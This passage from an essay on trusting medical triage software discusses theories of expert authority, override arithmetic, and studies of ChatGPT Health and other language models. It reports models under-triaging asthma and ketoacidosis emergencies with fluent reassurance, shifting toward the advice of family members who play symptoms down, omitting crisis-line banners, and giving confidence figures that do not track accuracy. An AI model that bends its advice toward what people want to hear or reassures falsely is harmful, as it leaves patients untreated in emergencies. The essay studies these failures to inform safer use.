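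Cases that justify overriding a formula are also rarer than people think. In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reviewed research in which clinicians could override a formula's conclusion when they saw reason to. The clinicians found too many exceptions and would have been right more often if they had always accepted the formula.

This warning is serious, but its force depends on which label people override. Suppose one of the two people with an emergency and a "not urgent" label overrides the route, which saves 100 units. Up to 100 of the other 784 people could then override it needlessly without making the total worse, so overriding would still be worthwhile if mistaken exceptions outnumbered correct ones by 99 to 1. Now suppose people start making exceptions to the emergency flag, for example by deciding that their pain is only indigestion.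 Each correct exception saves 1 unit and each mistaken one loses 100, so correct exceptions would have to outnumber mistaken ones by more than 100 to 1. The warning from Dawes and his co-authors is therefore most important for people who are talking themselves out of going to hospital.

Other users still have some reason to follow the route. If all 786 people with a "not urgent" label decide that they are exceptions, everybody escalates and the total cost goes back to 980. A useful test is whether someone else could check the reason for the exception, such as a drug, a pregnancy, a recent operation or a symptom that began after the user filled in the form. Feeling certain doesn't pass this test, because lay people are often certain but wrong.

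Group statistics can guide individual decisions, though some people reject the whole approach because statistics describe groups and they are individuals. The psychologist Gordon Allport argued similarly in 1942 that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it doesn't follow that a particular delinquent has an 80% chance of reoffending, because his own life determines what he will do. Dawes and his co-authors answer with the example of Russian roulette. Someone who must play once, and can choose between a gun with one bullet and a gun with five, wouldn't think the choice arbitrary just because it happens once. Allport is right that a person who knew all the causes could do better than the group figure. The woman with the fever knows of one cause that the classifier doesn't account for, and under the rule she can use it.

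### The case for letting a better judge decide

Philosophers have long disputed whether to weigh the verdict of a better judge or simply adopt it. Much of the dispute goes back to the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who set out what he called the service conception of authority in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). In *The Problem of Authority*, he later described the problem as how anyone could be justified in subjecting their will to someone else's.

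His answer has three parts. Under the *dependence thesis*, an authority should base its directives on reasons that already apply to the people it directs. Under the *normal justification thesis*, it has authority over them if they are likely to act on those reasons better by following its directives than by deciding for themselves. Under the *pre-emption thesis*, its directive then replaces their own reasons rather than being weighed alongside them.

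Linda Zagzebski extended this account from action to belief in *Epistemic Authority* (2012). On her view, if a patient conscientiously judges that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing her doctor than by trying to work it out herself, the doctor's belief replaces her other reasons. She still remembers those reasons but stops weighing them. Zagzebski compares this to stopping at a red light. A driver who accepts the authority of the law doesn't weigh the light against being in a hurry.

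Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, calls the main argument for this view the Track Record Argument. Applied to a user and a classifier, its steps are:

1. Over some range of cases, the classifier makes fewer mistakes than the user.
2. When they disagree, the user has no other information about which of them is right.
3. Suppose the user gives the classifier's verdict extra weight but still sometimes prefers her own. Where she ends up siding with the classifier, she makes mistakes at its rate. Where she doesn't, she makes them at her own higher rate.
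4. She would therefore make fewer mistakes by always adopting the verdict.
5. She wants to make as few mistakes as possible.
6. She should therefore let the verdict replace her own reasons.

Zagzebski supports the fourth step with experiments on guessing which of two lights will flash. If the green light flashes 75% of the time, rats learn to choose green every time and are right 75% of the time. People tend to choose green about 75% of the time, as if they could predict the exceptions. If they can't, they are right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

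### Lackey's objection

Lackey argues that people should treat an expert's verdict as evidence and weigh it with everything else they know. One of her objections is that the last step of the argument doesn't follow. Even if users should always do as the classifier recommends, they could treat its verdict as evidence strong enough to always outweigh the rest. Their record would be the same, and the verdict wouldn't have replaced any of their other reasons.

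She also denies that always following an authority is the best policy. A person who follows it except when its verdict is highly doubtful will do better than the rats. In the earlier example of 40 disagreements, someone who rejected the classifier's route only for patients on immune-suppressing drugs would have been right more often than someone who always followed it.

Zagzebski considers absurd advice, such as a doctor's prescription of 4,000 pills an hour. She argues that a patient can reject it because the patient trusts her own belief that nobody should take so many pills more than she trusts the doctor's authority. Lackey replies that this patient is still weighing the doctor's advice against her own reasons. The prescription seems absurd only because she compares it with what she already knows about pills, which she was supposed to have set aside. Weighing also helps a patient choose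 when authorities conflict. If a symptom checker recommends a pharmacist and a nurse on the phone recommends an ambulance, a patient who lets each recommendation replace all her other reasons has no way to choose between them.

Defenders of pre-emption have narrowed it in response. Hexsel defends a version that lets people rationally disagree with an authority, but only in a limited range of cases. *Preemptive Authority* argues that some outrageous verdicts are true, so a lay person shouldn't reject one merely because it seems outrageous. In triage, for example, a man whose only complaint is an aching jaw may find it ridiculous when an app tells him to call an ambulance, because he doesn't know that jaw pain can be a sign of a heart attack.

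### Which view fits a triage classifier

Whether a user should follow the route depends on the second step of the Track Record Argument. Raz included this step as a condition, that there is "no other relevant information available". The condition more or less holds for the symptoms that the woman typed into the form. The classifier had the same information and is better at interpreting it, so she should set aside her own interpretation, much as Raz and Zagzebski recommend. The condition fails for the drug because the classifier never had that information, so its verdict can't replace the reason the drug provides.

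Under the expected-cost rule, the user starts with the probability associated with the classifier's label, not her own guess, and adjusts it only for facts the classifier did not have. Lackey's view better describes the whole procedure, because the label is evidence that other evidence can outweigh. But the label already reflects the symptoms the classifier used, so people who add it to their own reading of the same symptoms will count those symptoms twice.

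*Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) distinguishes general expertise from authority on a particular question, which depends on how well founded someone's belief about that question is. A classifier with an excellent record on fevers may therefore have no authority on a woman's fever if it doesn't know about a drug she is taking.

A classifier also falls short of Lackey's model of experts as advisors, who should be able to explain their view and answer challenges to it. In one of her examples, an oncologist tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer only because a reliable colleague mentioned it to her in passing. The oncologist may know that the diagnosis is true, but she has seen none of the test results. Lackey argues that an expert shouldn't assert a diagnosis on that basis because she can't answer questions about it. A receptionist who reads out "routine" from a screen is in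 much the same position, so the caller receives evidence but not advice in Lackey's sense.

Lange applies the dispute directly to AI and sides with Lackey. In his account, users should withhold or reconsider their deference to an AI authority in four situations:

- The question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system, as when a parent uses a tool for adults to assess a baby.
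- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

Outside these four situations, users should defer to the route without weighing the evidence. This is closer to pre-emption with exceptions than the name "total evidence" suggests. The list is a useful checklist for triage, but it doesn't specify how strong a reason has to be. Under the fourth item, any plausible new fact would reopen the question, even one that is only slightly more common in emergencies. In the worked example, the expected-cost rule sets the minimum strength at a ratio of 3.9.

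Lange also thinks that few current AI systems qualify as authorities. A system would need sustained accuracy in its domain, ongoing reliability checks, and a way for users to notice when one of the four situations has arisen. He considers narrow medical imaging systems the closest, when they have undergone rigorous clinical validation and clinicians can second-guess odd results. A triage tool that shows a patient one word and no error rate falls far short of these requirements.

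Under Raz's dependence thesis, a customer has no duty to treat a route as binding if it is meant to keep customers away from expensive staff, however accurate the classifier, because such a route isn't based on the customer's own reasons. Lackey raises a related worry about human experts in *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert*, arguing that people who have stopped weighing their own evidence are badly placed to notice when an expert is taking advantage of them. Hexsel replies that his narrower version of pre-emption doesn't leave them at the expert's mercy. A customer can protect himself more easily by asking who saves money if he accepts the route.

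### Downward routes need more checking

In the worked example, a downward route takes less evidence to overturn than an upward one. To overturn a "not urgent" label, the user needs a new fact that is 3.9 times as common in emergencies as in other cases. Someone with a flag has odds of an emergency of about 1 to 11, and to bring those odds below 1 to 100 the user needs a fact that is about nine times as common among people without an emergency.

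Downward errors do about as much total harm as unneeded escalations. The 2 missed emergencies account for 200 units of harm and the 196 unneeded escalations for 196. But the harm from the missed emergencies falls on two people, while the harm from the escalations is spread over 196.

A better reason for a patient to check a downward route is that she is often the only person who can catch an error in it. A patient who follows an upward route soon meets a nurse or a paramedic, who can examine her and send her home. But if she follows a wrong downward route, she stays home, and the error goes uncorrected until she gets worse.

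Most users can check a "not urgent" label without going to hospital, for example by phoning a nurse or asking a pharmacist. The formula compares only two choices and leaves out these easier ones. The expected loss from staying at home on the label is about a quarter of *O*. If an unneeded hospital visit takes four hours, a phone call that reliably settled the question would be worth making even if it took nearly an hour. Real calls are less reliable, so they are worth somewhat less time. A user can also decide in advance what would change her mind, for example that she will go in if her temperature is still rising at midnight. This takes almost no effort and limits how long an error can last.

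The asymmetry can reverse when the upward route is restrictive. Suppose a welfare office's software sends a claim for investigation and the office stops payments until someone has reviewed it. An unneeded investigation is then the more worrying mistake, because it may cost the claimant a month's rent and, unlike a referral to a nurse, doesn't offer her help. The expected-cost rule is of little use to her, however, because she can't decline the route.

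### When an override delays someone sicker

So far *O* has included only losses to the user. But triage exists because there are not enough clinicians, ambulances or caseworkers to serve everyone at once, so when one person takes a place, someone else doesn't get it.

In the earlier example, clinicians can call back 150 people in a day, in order of arrival, and the classifier flags 214. If the woman with the fever rings the service and insists until someone adds her to the list, it grows to 215 people, but clinicians can still make only 150 calls. Her chance of an emergency is 2.5%, compared with an average of 8.4% for the people already on the list. If 1,000 women like her did this, each on a different day, clinicians would reach about 17 more emergencies among the women and about 59 fewer among everyone else.

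She is right to override the route if she considers only herself, but her override makes things worse overall that day. Adding a person to a crowded list increases the number of emergencies that clinicians reach only if that person's chance of an emergency is higher than the list's average. To raise her chance of an emergency to 8.4% after a "not urgent" label, she would need a fact about 36 times as common in emergencies as in other cases, rather than 3.9 times.

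A user who overrides the app's advice may delay other people, depending on how busy the service is and how it orders its list. When 113 people are on the list, there is room for 37 more, and her override delays nobody. If clinicians called people in order of risk, she could delay only those less likely than she is to have an emergency. Hospitals get some of this benefit by reassessing people on arrival, so a patient who goes to the emergency department against the app's advice doesn't automatically go ahead of anyone sicker.

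How she overrides the route also matters. If she tells the service about the drug, it can estimate her risk better and compare her with the others. If she claims to have chest pain when she has none, she gets a higher place than her risk justifies. Exaggeration also makes the flag less informative for everyone, because a smaller share of the flagged cases are real emergencies.

Raz's account suggests that the service has a stronger claim to decide the woman's place in the queue than to decide how ill she is. She knows something about her own body that the service has no information about. But her place in the queue also depends on who else is waiting, which only the service can check, and other people's needs are among the reasons that apply to her.

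That claim holds only if the service orders people by need. A support desk that ranks callers by how much they spend can't ask a customer to wait for the sake of someone worse off. Even an honest, overstretched service can't expect patients to withhold relevant facts, because it needs those facts to rank people accurately. The woman should report the drug however busy the service is. She then has good reason to accept the place it gives her, provided it has taken the drug into account and she can call again if she gets worse.

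### What users can know without the error rates

The decision often stays the same over a wide range of figures, so users can often make it without exact ones. Hardly any user has the exact figures, because services seldom publish their rates of under-triage, and a person with a high temperature at night isn't going to calculate a likelihood ratio.

Suppose a user has a "not urgent" label and nothing to add, and a missed emergency would be 100 times as bad for her as an unneeded escalation. The classifier in the example misses 2 of the 20 emergencies, but she should still follow the route if it missed up to 7 with the same specificity. Specificity matters even less to her. If a classifier caught 94% of the emergencies among the 1,000 contacts, the rate that Brown and colleagues reported for PATCHS against staff labels, following its "not urgent" label would make sense even if it correctly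 recognised only an eighth of the non-emergencies. A user therefore needs to know roughly how many emergencies the classifier misses and how common emergencies are among people like her, but not its false alarm rate.

Users also know things that the service doesn't. They know what the form gave them no chance to enter and whether their symptoms have changed since they filled it in. They also know how much trouble a wasted trip would cause them and whether they will be alone that night.

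Users can't measure how much more common a fact is in emergencies, but other people have sometimes already judged which facts matter. Cancer clinics often give chemotherapy patients a card that tells them to ring at once if they develop a fever. The clinic has in effect judged that a fever is enough to make these patients' cases urgent. If an online form never asked about chemotherapy and returns "not urgent", the patient should follow the card. Medicine leaflets and hospital discharge letters often contain similar instructions. These are a better guide than a patient's own estimate, because the people who wrote them had seen many such cases and had no particular wish to be reassured.

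When a user can't even find out whether anyone has tested the classifier, its label gives her little reason to change her initial estimate. In the example, that estimate was 2%, twice the threshold, so she should look for a second opinion as though she had never filled in the form. For a blocked nose, her initial estimate would be far below 1%, so she could stay at home whatever the software recommended, unless it gave her a reason she could check.

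## Overtrust: following a wrong route

A wrong "not urgent" label looks the same as a correct one. Patients can judge it only by how convincing it sounds, how well the software did last time, and perhaps how much they want to hear that they can wait. Each of these can lead them to trust the software more than its accuracy justifies, and they may then follow a route they should have questioned.

### Why reassurance is easy to believe

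Patients can learn very little about whether a triage tool works from their own experience with it. In the earlier example of 1,000 contacts, 2 of the 786 people labelled "not urgent" had an emergency. Someone who gets ten such labels over the years therefore has a 97% chance that all ten are right. A worthless tool that labelled everybody "not urgent" would still give its user an 82% chance of ten right answers in a row, because only 2% of contacts are emergencies. Ten correct "not urgent" labels are thus only about 1.2 times as likely with the good tool as with the worthless one.

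Chat services also explain their advice in fluent prose addressed to the user. For *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 24 people in Germany who had just used a symptom checker or ChatGPT to assess a patient's symptoms. Some trusted the answer more when it seemed personal or when the exchange felt like talking to someone.

Relief is a plausible third cause, since most people would rather stay at home than spend the night in an emergency department. If relief matters much, people would be more likely to follow advice to wait than advice to seek care. An earlier trial by the same research group in Berlin can be used to roughly check this.

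### An app that always disagreed

In *Determinants of Laypersons’ Trust in Medical Decision Aids*, Kopka, Schmieding and colleagues (2022) gave 494 people in the United States, none of them medical professionals, a short description of a man with itchy, scaly skin between his toes. The participants decided whether he needed health care or could look after himself, and rated how certain they were. They then saw the results screen of a made-up symptom checker, which the researchers had programmed to contradict each participant's answer, and decided again.

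Of the 494, 384 (78%) changed their answer to match the app's. Among those the app told to look after the problem at home, 80% switched, compared with 77% of those it told to seek care. That difference could be due to chance, so the trial gives little support to the idea that relief drives over-reliance. It isn't a strong test, though, because people are unlikely to worry much about someone else's athlete's foot, so being told to treat it at home would bring them little relief.

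The man had athlete's foot, and an expert panel had judged self-care sufficient. The app therefore gave wrong advice to the 307 participants who had first chosen self-care and right advice to the 187 who had first chosen health care. Relative AI reliance was 80% but relative self-reliance was only 23%, so participants accepted wrong advice almost as often as right advice. The share of participants with the right answer fell from 62% to 45%.

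Following an app is reasonable if it is better than one's own judgement, but the participants knew nothing about this app, and most had no good way to tell which kind of advice they were getting. Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel (2025), in *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, reviewed 19 studies and found that symptom checkers chose the right level of care in 11.5% to 90.0% of cases, compared with 47.3% to 62.4% for lay people. Switching to the app's answer would be sensible with the best of these apps and a serious mistake with the worst, and 78% of the participants switched without knowing how accurate their app was.

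The picture shown beside the advice made no detectable difference. Between 76% and 79% of participants in each group switched, whether they saw a photograph of a doctor, an icon representing AI or a plain company logo. The trial's headline figure is hard to apply to a real emergency because the trial used a single harmless case. Seeing a doctor would have been perfectly reasonable in that case, so participants who gave way lost only a small bonus. People with chest pain might be more or less willing to give up their first opinion.

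### Certain and wrong

Certainty protected participants less than one might expect. Of the 34 who had rated themselves 100% certain, 19 still switched to the app's answer.

People who doubt their own triage judgement may be right to. *The Triage Capability of Laypersons* (Kopka, Feufel and colleagues, 2022) analysed the answers of 91 lay people who had each judged 45 patient descriptions without help. They made 1,603 errors, and said they were rather or very certain in 1,267 of them (79%). This partly reflects overconfidence, but they were also certain in 83% of all their answers. They were wrong 38% of the time when certain and 47% of the time when uncertain, so their certainty was only a weak sign that they were right.

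Someone who opens a symptom checker only when in doubt would therefore have used it for about a fifth of these misjudged cases. Lay people were also bad at recognising emergencies, where a mistake matters most. They identified only 67.5% of them, while correctly classing 89.6% of the other cases as non-emergencies.

Even when someone who is wrongly certain asks an app, the app has only that person's account, so its agreement does not independently confirm their belief.

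### The ChatGPT Health test

Large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have made this kind of reassurance much easier to get. On 7 January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a part of ChatGPT that gives health guidance, including advice on how soon to see a clinician. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began testing it two days later (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026).

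They wrote 30 clinical scenarios, each in one version with symptoms and history only and another that added measurements such as blood tests. Each of these 60 descriptions went to ChatGPT Health in 16 variants, which changed the patient's race and gender, whether the patient had trouble getting to care, and whether family or friends had played down the symptoms. That made 960 responses. The prompt required ChatGPT Health to choose one of four routes by letter, and three physicians had decided beforehand which route was correct. In half the descriptions they accepted either of two neighbouring routes. The other half had a single right answer, with these results:

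| Correct route | Scenarios | Right | Under-triaged | Over-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 4 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| See a doctor in the next few weeks | 4 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 5 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 2 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

Some reports mistake these accuracy rates for failure rates. Epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) described ChatGPT Health as most error-prone in non-urgent cases (35%) and emergencies (48%), but the failure rates were 65% and 52%. The mistake makes the system look better than it was and contradicts the 52% under-triage rate that the same report gives later.

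The 51.6% under-triage rate comes from only two medical conditions. ChatGPT Health under-triaged a worsening asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, in 5 of 32. In all 33 of these responses, it recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. When a peer reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies, the researchers added four textbook ones: stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department in all 128 responses about these.

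The under-triage rate pooled across the six conditions is 17%, but this average would mislead nearly everyone who relied on it, because the rate was much lower for stroke and much higher for asthma. In the published peer review file, the same reviewer also objected that the figure of 960 responses overstates the amount of testing, because the variants mostly didn't change the answer.

The answers about asthma show how a fluent, reassuring response can be wrong. The patient had been wheezing for 12 hours and had only partial relief after using a rescue inhaler four times. In the version with measurements, carbon dioxide was also building up in the blood, a sign that breathing may soon fail. One response found it reassuring that the patient was "still talking in full sentences and not using accessory muscles" (the extra muscles people use when they struggle to breathe). Both observations were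 true, but they described how bad the attack was at that moment, and the danger was that it would get worse.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that ChatGPT Health did not reliably show its banner with a crisis line's number when a message described suicidal thoughts. Across seven scenarios, each in two versions, the banner appeared for only 4 of the 14 descriptions. In one scenario, it appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained no laboratory results and in none of the 16 when it contained normal ones, although blood tests have no bearing on whether someone needs a crisis line. Anyone having suicidal thoughts should contact a crisis line or go to an emergency department, whether or not a banner appears.

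### When friends play the symptoms down

In the cases with two acceptable routes, ChatGPT Health's answer shifted four times as often when family or friends had remarked that the symptoms were nothing much (32 of 240 responses, compared with 8 of 240 without such a remark). Ramaswamy and colleagues report an odds ratio of 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6), which comes from a statistical model that allows for differences between cases and doesn't mean that shifts were twelve times as common.

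Of the 40 shifts, 21 were towards less urgent care and the rest were towards more urgent care. Only 3 of the 480 answers in these cases were less urgent than the physicians would accept. In clear cases that needed a doctor within 48 hours or more urgent care, under-triage was slightly lower with the remark (13.4%) than without it (17.9%), though chance could explain the difference.

This test is weaker evidence of the risk than the odds ratio suggests, but the risk is still worth taking seriously. A patient might enter her symptoms and add that her husband thinks she is overreacting. If the software's answer then matches his view, she may mistake it for an independent second opinion. She can avoid this by leaving his opinion out.

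### Did the answer format cause the failures?

OpenAI told Pulse, a magazine for GPs, that the test didn't reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health, and that the company continually updates the model. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera, researchers at Macquarie University in Sydney, made the first objection in more detail in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* (2026). They argued that the prompts resembled an exam. The model had to answer with a letter, using only the information in the message, and couldn't ask clarifying questions.

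The Macquarie researchers tested five other models on 17 scenarios of their own. Their most striking result comes from an asthma case, which they ran 25 times per model with a forced letter and 25 times with a free-text answer:

| Model | Emergency care, forced letter | Emergency care, free text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
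| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

For three of the models, the letter format was enough to turn a correct recommendation into under-triage. Dropping the exam conditions had a much smaller effect across all 17 scenarios, where it raised accuracy from 63.6% to 70.1%.

The supplementary results of Fraile Navarro and colleagues' study make its title hard to accept. When they ran the original prompts released by Ramaswamy's team, which still required a letter as the answer, GPT-5.2 chose emergency care in all 16 asthma variants and all 16 ketoacidosis variants. They then removed the exam instructions from one of the asthma prompts, leaving only the patient's message, and ran it twice on each of five models. Removing the format made the advice on this prompt less safe, since none of the ten free-text answers recommended emergency care, while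 two of the five models had recommended it with the full exam format.

On the original prompts, Claude Opus 4.6 was also highly sensitive to other people's reassurance. It recommended emergency care in 13 of 16 responses when nobody had played down the symptoms, but in 3 of 16 when somebody had. These were clear emergencies, and Ramaswamy's team had found no such effect in ChatGPT Health for cases of that kind.

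The critique has other limitations. It didn't test ChatGPT Health, the product it defends, because the researchers couldn't get access to it in Australia. The original study's log shows that the product ran on a version of GPT-5 mini, a smaller model than any GPT model in the critique. Language models wrote the 17 scenarios under a clinician's direction, and two of the models being tested, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, also judged the free-text answers. Every test was still a single message with no follow-up.

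Ramaswamy's team had argued that real use would probably be no safer than their test, since their descriptions were complete and well organised and real patients' messages often aren't. Fraile Navarro's team replied that a real conversation also gives the model a chance to ask questions. Neither study can settle this, because neither involved patients. Together they show that the same model can give different routes for the same illness depending on how someone words the message, so a user who gets a reassuring answer might have got a different one with different wording. The Macquarie group later added GPT-5.3 Instant, which did better overall without the exam format (81.5% against 72.9%) but worse on one of the asthma prompts, so a newer model with a higher average can still be less safe for a particular patient.

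### The person and the software together

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study with real people. The researchers gave each of 1,298 people in the UK one or two of ten medical scenarios to treat as their own. Participants chose among five courses of action, from self-care to an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home, which for most meant a web search or their own knowledge.

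When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants using the same models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group identified the right action just as often and a relevant condition more often than these participants.

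The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, depending on the model, and participants left many of the correct suggestions out of their answers. On average, the models suggested about two possible conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions that participants finally listed, 39% were correct, so they chose only slightly better than they would have at random.

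Bean and colleagues read 30 of the transcripts closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information that the model needed, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the same kind of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. A participant who had to justify a choice wrote that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

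These models date from 2024. Newer ones would probably score higher when tested alone, but Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether people using them would also do better. Tests with simulated patients can't answer that question. When the researchers replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient, the model chose the right action 57.3% of the time, much more often than the real participants did, and its results only weakly predicted theirs.

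Overtrust doesn't explain the whole gap, since participants who ignored a correct suggestion trusted the model too little, at least at that point. But the gap means that test scores can mislead anyone who uses them to decide how far to trust a chatbot, because they measure how the model performs with complete information and no user in between. The user needs to know how often people like her end up with the right route when they use the chatbot.

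Triage software's advertised sensitivity can be much higher than the share of people with emergencies who get emergency care after using it. Suppose that software catches 90% of emergencies when patients describe them fully and 50% when they leave out something important. Of 20 people with an emergency, 12 give a full description and 8 don't, so the software flags about 15. If a third of those people stay at home anyway, only about 10 of the 20 (50%) get emergency care, although the developer can truthfully advertise a sensitivity of 90%.

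People can also choose more accurately with a tool's advice than alone. In the 2025 trial, Kopka and colleagues showed 600 people in Germany descriptions that real patients had written while deciding whether to seek care. Participants chose a level of care, then chose again after seeing advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom checker that had done well in earlier tests. With Ada, accuracy rose from 53.2% to 64.5%, about 34 more correct answers among 301 people. With ChatGPT, it barely changed, from 54.8% to 54.2%.

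Ada had solved 19 of the same 27 cases (70%) in an earlier study, so even here people using it did a little worse than Ada did alone. The researchers had also done the hard part for them by entering the symptoms, and showed them only the result. People who had to describe their own symptoms might have gained less.

### Explanations and stated confidence

Making the software explain its answers can increase over-reliance. In the law school admission experiment described earlier, Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. A fluent explanation can reassure people even when the answer is wrong.

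*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) reports five experiments with 731 participants, who solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made the AI's answer much easier to check. If checking is still hard work, people have little reason to do it.

Some medical explanations contain a fact that a patient can look up and use to reject a wrong route. In one of its failures, ChatGPT Health described the pattern as most consistent with "early or mild diabetic ketoacidosis" but still recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. A person with diabetes who searches for that name or finds it in a clinic leaflet will learn that it is an emergency. The asthma explanations were less useful because a patient would have to know how asthma attacks develop to spot the error.

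Another common proposal is to show how confident the software is, and some of the people Kopka's team interviewed asked for this. It helps only if confidence is higher when the software is right. Ramaswamy's team had ChatGPT Health attach a confidence figure to each answer. According to the peer review file, the figure averaged 79.3% for correct answers and 76.1% for wrong ones. Most of this small gap arose because some cases were easier than others. Among answers to the same case, higher confidence didn't predict a right answer, so the figure wouldn't help a patient decide whether to go to hospital.

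Telling patients that their case is close to the threshold would be more useful, for the reasons given in the previous section, but a classifier can do that only if its scores are accurate. A number that a chatbot gives when asked can't replace an accurate score.

### Answering before seeing the route

Another way to reduce over-reliance is to make people think before they see the advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such methods with 199 participants: asking people to decide first, making them wait for the AI's answer, and showing the answer only on request. Taken together, these methods reduced over-reliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation. However, participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more.

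Deciding before seeing the app's advice is not a strong safeguard by itself. Everyone in Kopka's 2022 trial decided first, and 78% still switched to the app's advice. The trial had no group that saw the advice straight away, so we can't tell whether even more people would have followed it without deciding first.

Making people stick to their own answers is also risky, because they miss many emergencies. If a patient thinks she should stay at home and the software advises an ambulance, the software shouldn't encourage her to defend her view. It would be safer to compare her first answer with the software's advice and act on whichever is more urgent.

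The earlier example of 1,000 contacts suggests when that would be worthwhile. Suppose the users can tell emergencies from other cases as well as the lay people in Kopka's analysis, and that they and the classifier make their mistakes independently. If everyone acts on the more urgent answer, missed emergencies fall from 2 to about 0.65 on average, and unneeded escalations rise from 196 to about 278. If a missed emergency still counts as 100 unneeded escalations, the total harm falls from the equivalent of 396 unneeded escalations to about 343.

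Assuming that patients and the classifier err independently is generous to the rule, because the software works from the patient's own account. If patients catch neither of the two emergencies that the classifier misses, the rule only adds 82 unneeded trips, and the total penalty rises to 478. The rule breaks even if patients catch about 41% of the emergencies that the classifier misses. Lay people caught 67.5% of emergencies overall, but the ones that software misses are probably harder than average, and none of these studies measured how many of those emergencies lay people catch. Like any override, the rule is more promising for patients who know something the software wasn't told.

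### Deciding in advance when to look again

For some symptoms, the safest course is not to ask the software. In *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), Mount Sinai, which ran the ChatGPT Health test, advises people with chest pain, shortness of breath, severe allergic reactions or changes in mental state to seek medical care directly. This list would have covered 28 of the 33 under-triaged responses, if the wheezing patient counts as short of breath. It would have missed the ketoacidosis patient, who was thirsty, slightly sick and passing a lot of urine. It would also send many people with harmless chest pain to a doctor, an effect the test didn't measure.

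For everything else, a "not urgent" label should come with a list of changes that should prompt a reassessment. Doctors call this safety-netting. It is particularly useful against over-reliance because a patient who accepts a wrong label can still discover the error later.

Suppose all 786 people labelled "not urgent" receive such a list, and by midnight one of the two with an emergency has developed a symptom on it, as have 39 of the other 784. If all 40 go to hospital, the list has caught one emergency and added 39 unneeded trips. An emergency caught late does more harm than one caught at once, but the list is still worthwhile if going at midnight avoids more than 39% of the harm of missing it.

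A list of warning symptoms can help a patient reject wrong advice only if the symptoms appear early enough. One of ChatGPT Health's wrong answers about ketoacidosis told the patient to seek emergency care sooner if she had "persistent vomiting", but she already needed emergency care, so the advice would only have made her wait until she was worse. A list for asthma that began with being unable to speak in full sentences would have the same fault. A better list would tell the patient to seek emergency care if the inhaler stops giving full relief or its effect wears off sooner than usual. A patient who had read that before opening the app would have had a reason to reject its advice.

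## Undertrust: refusing a sound route

A man fills in an online form about his chest pain, gets an emergency flag and stays home because he thinks these programs send everyone to hospital. He is partly right, since most flags in the example of 1,000 contacts were false alarms. But if a missed emergency is 100 times as bad as an unneeded trip, ignoring a flag is on average as bad as about 7.5 unneeded trips. Going to hospital despite a "not urgent" label is on average only as bad as about 0.74 unneeded trips.

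Undertrust is one reason people refuse sound routes. Some also refuse because they hate being passed from one desk to another, and others because they believe, sometimes correctly, that the software is bad.

### Losing confidence after seeing a mistake

*Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to choose a human's judgement over an algorithm's even when the algorithm is more accurate. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments on this tendency, each with between 206 and 1,036 participants. In three, participants used application forms to predict how well real business students had done. In the other two, they predicted how US states ranked by number of departing airline passengers. The researchers had built a statistical model for each task, using the same kinds of information that participants saw.

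In four of the experiments, the researchers showed each participant the model's results, a human's results, both or neither during a practice round. The human was usually the participant, but in one experiment it was an earlier participant. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or the human's.

The model was better in every experiment. The humans' errors were 15 to 29% larger than the model's for students and 90 to 97% larger for airline passengers. Yet participants who had seen the model perform were less likely to bet on it than those who hadn't. People who saw both sets of results were among the least likely to choose the model, even though 610 of those 741 people (83%) saw it beat the human. Seeing the model's mistakes lowered confidence in it in all four experiments, while seeing the human's larger mistakes lowered confidence in the human in only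 one.

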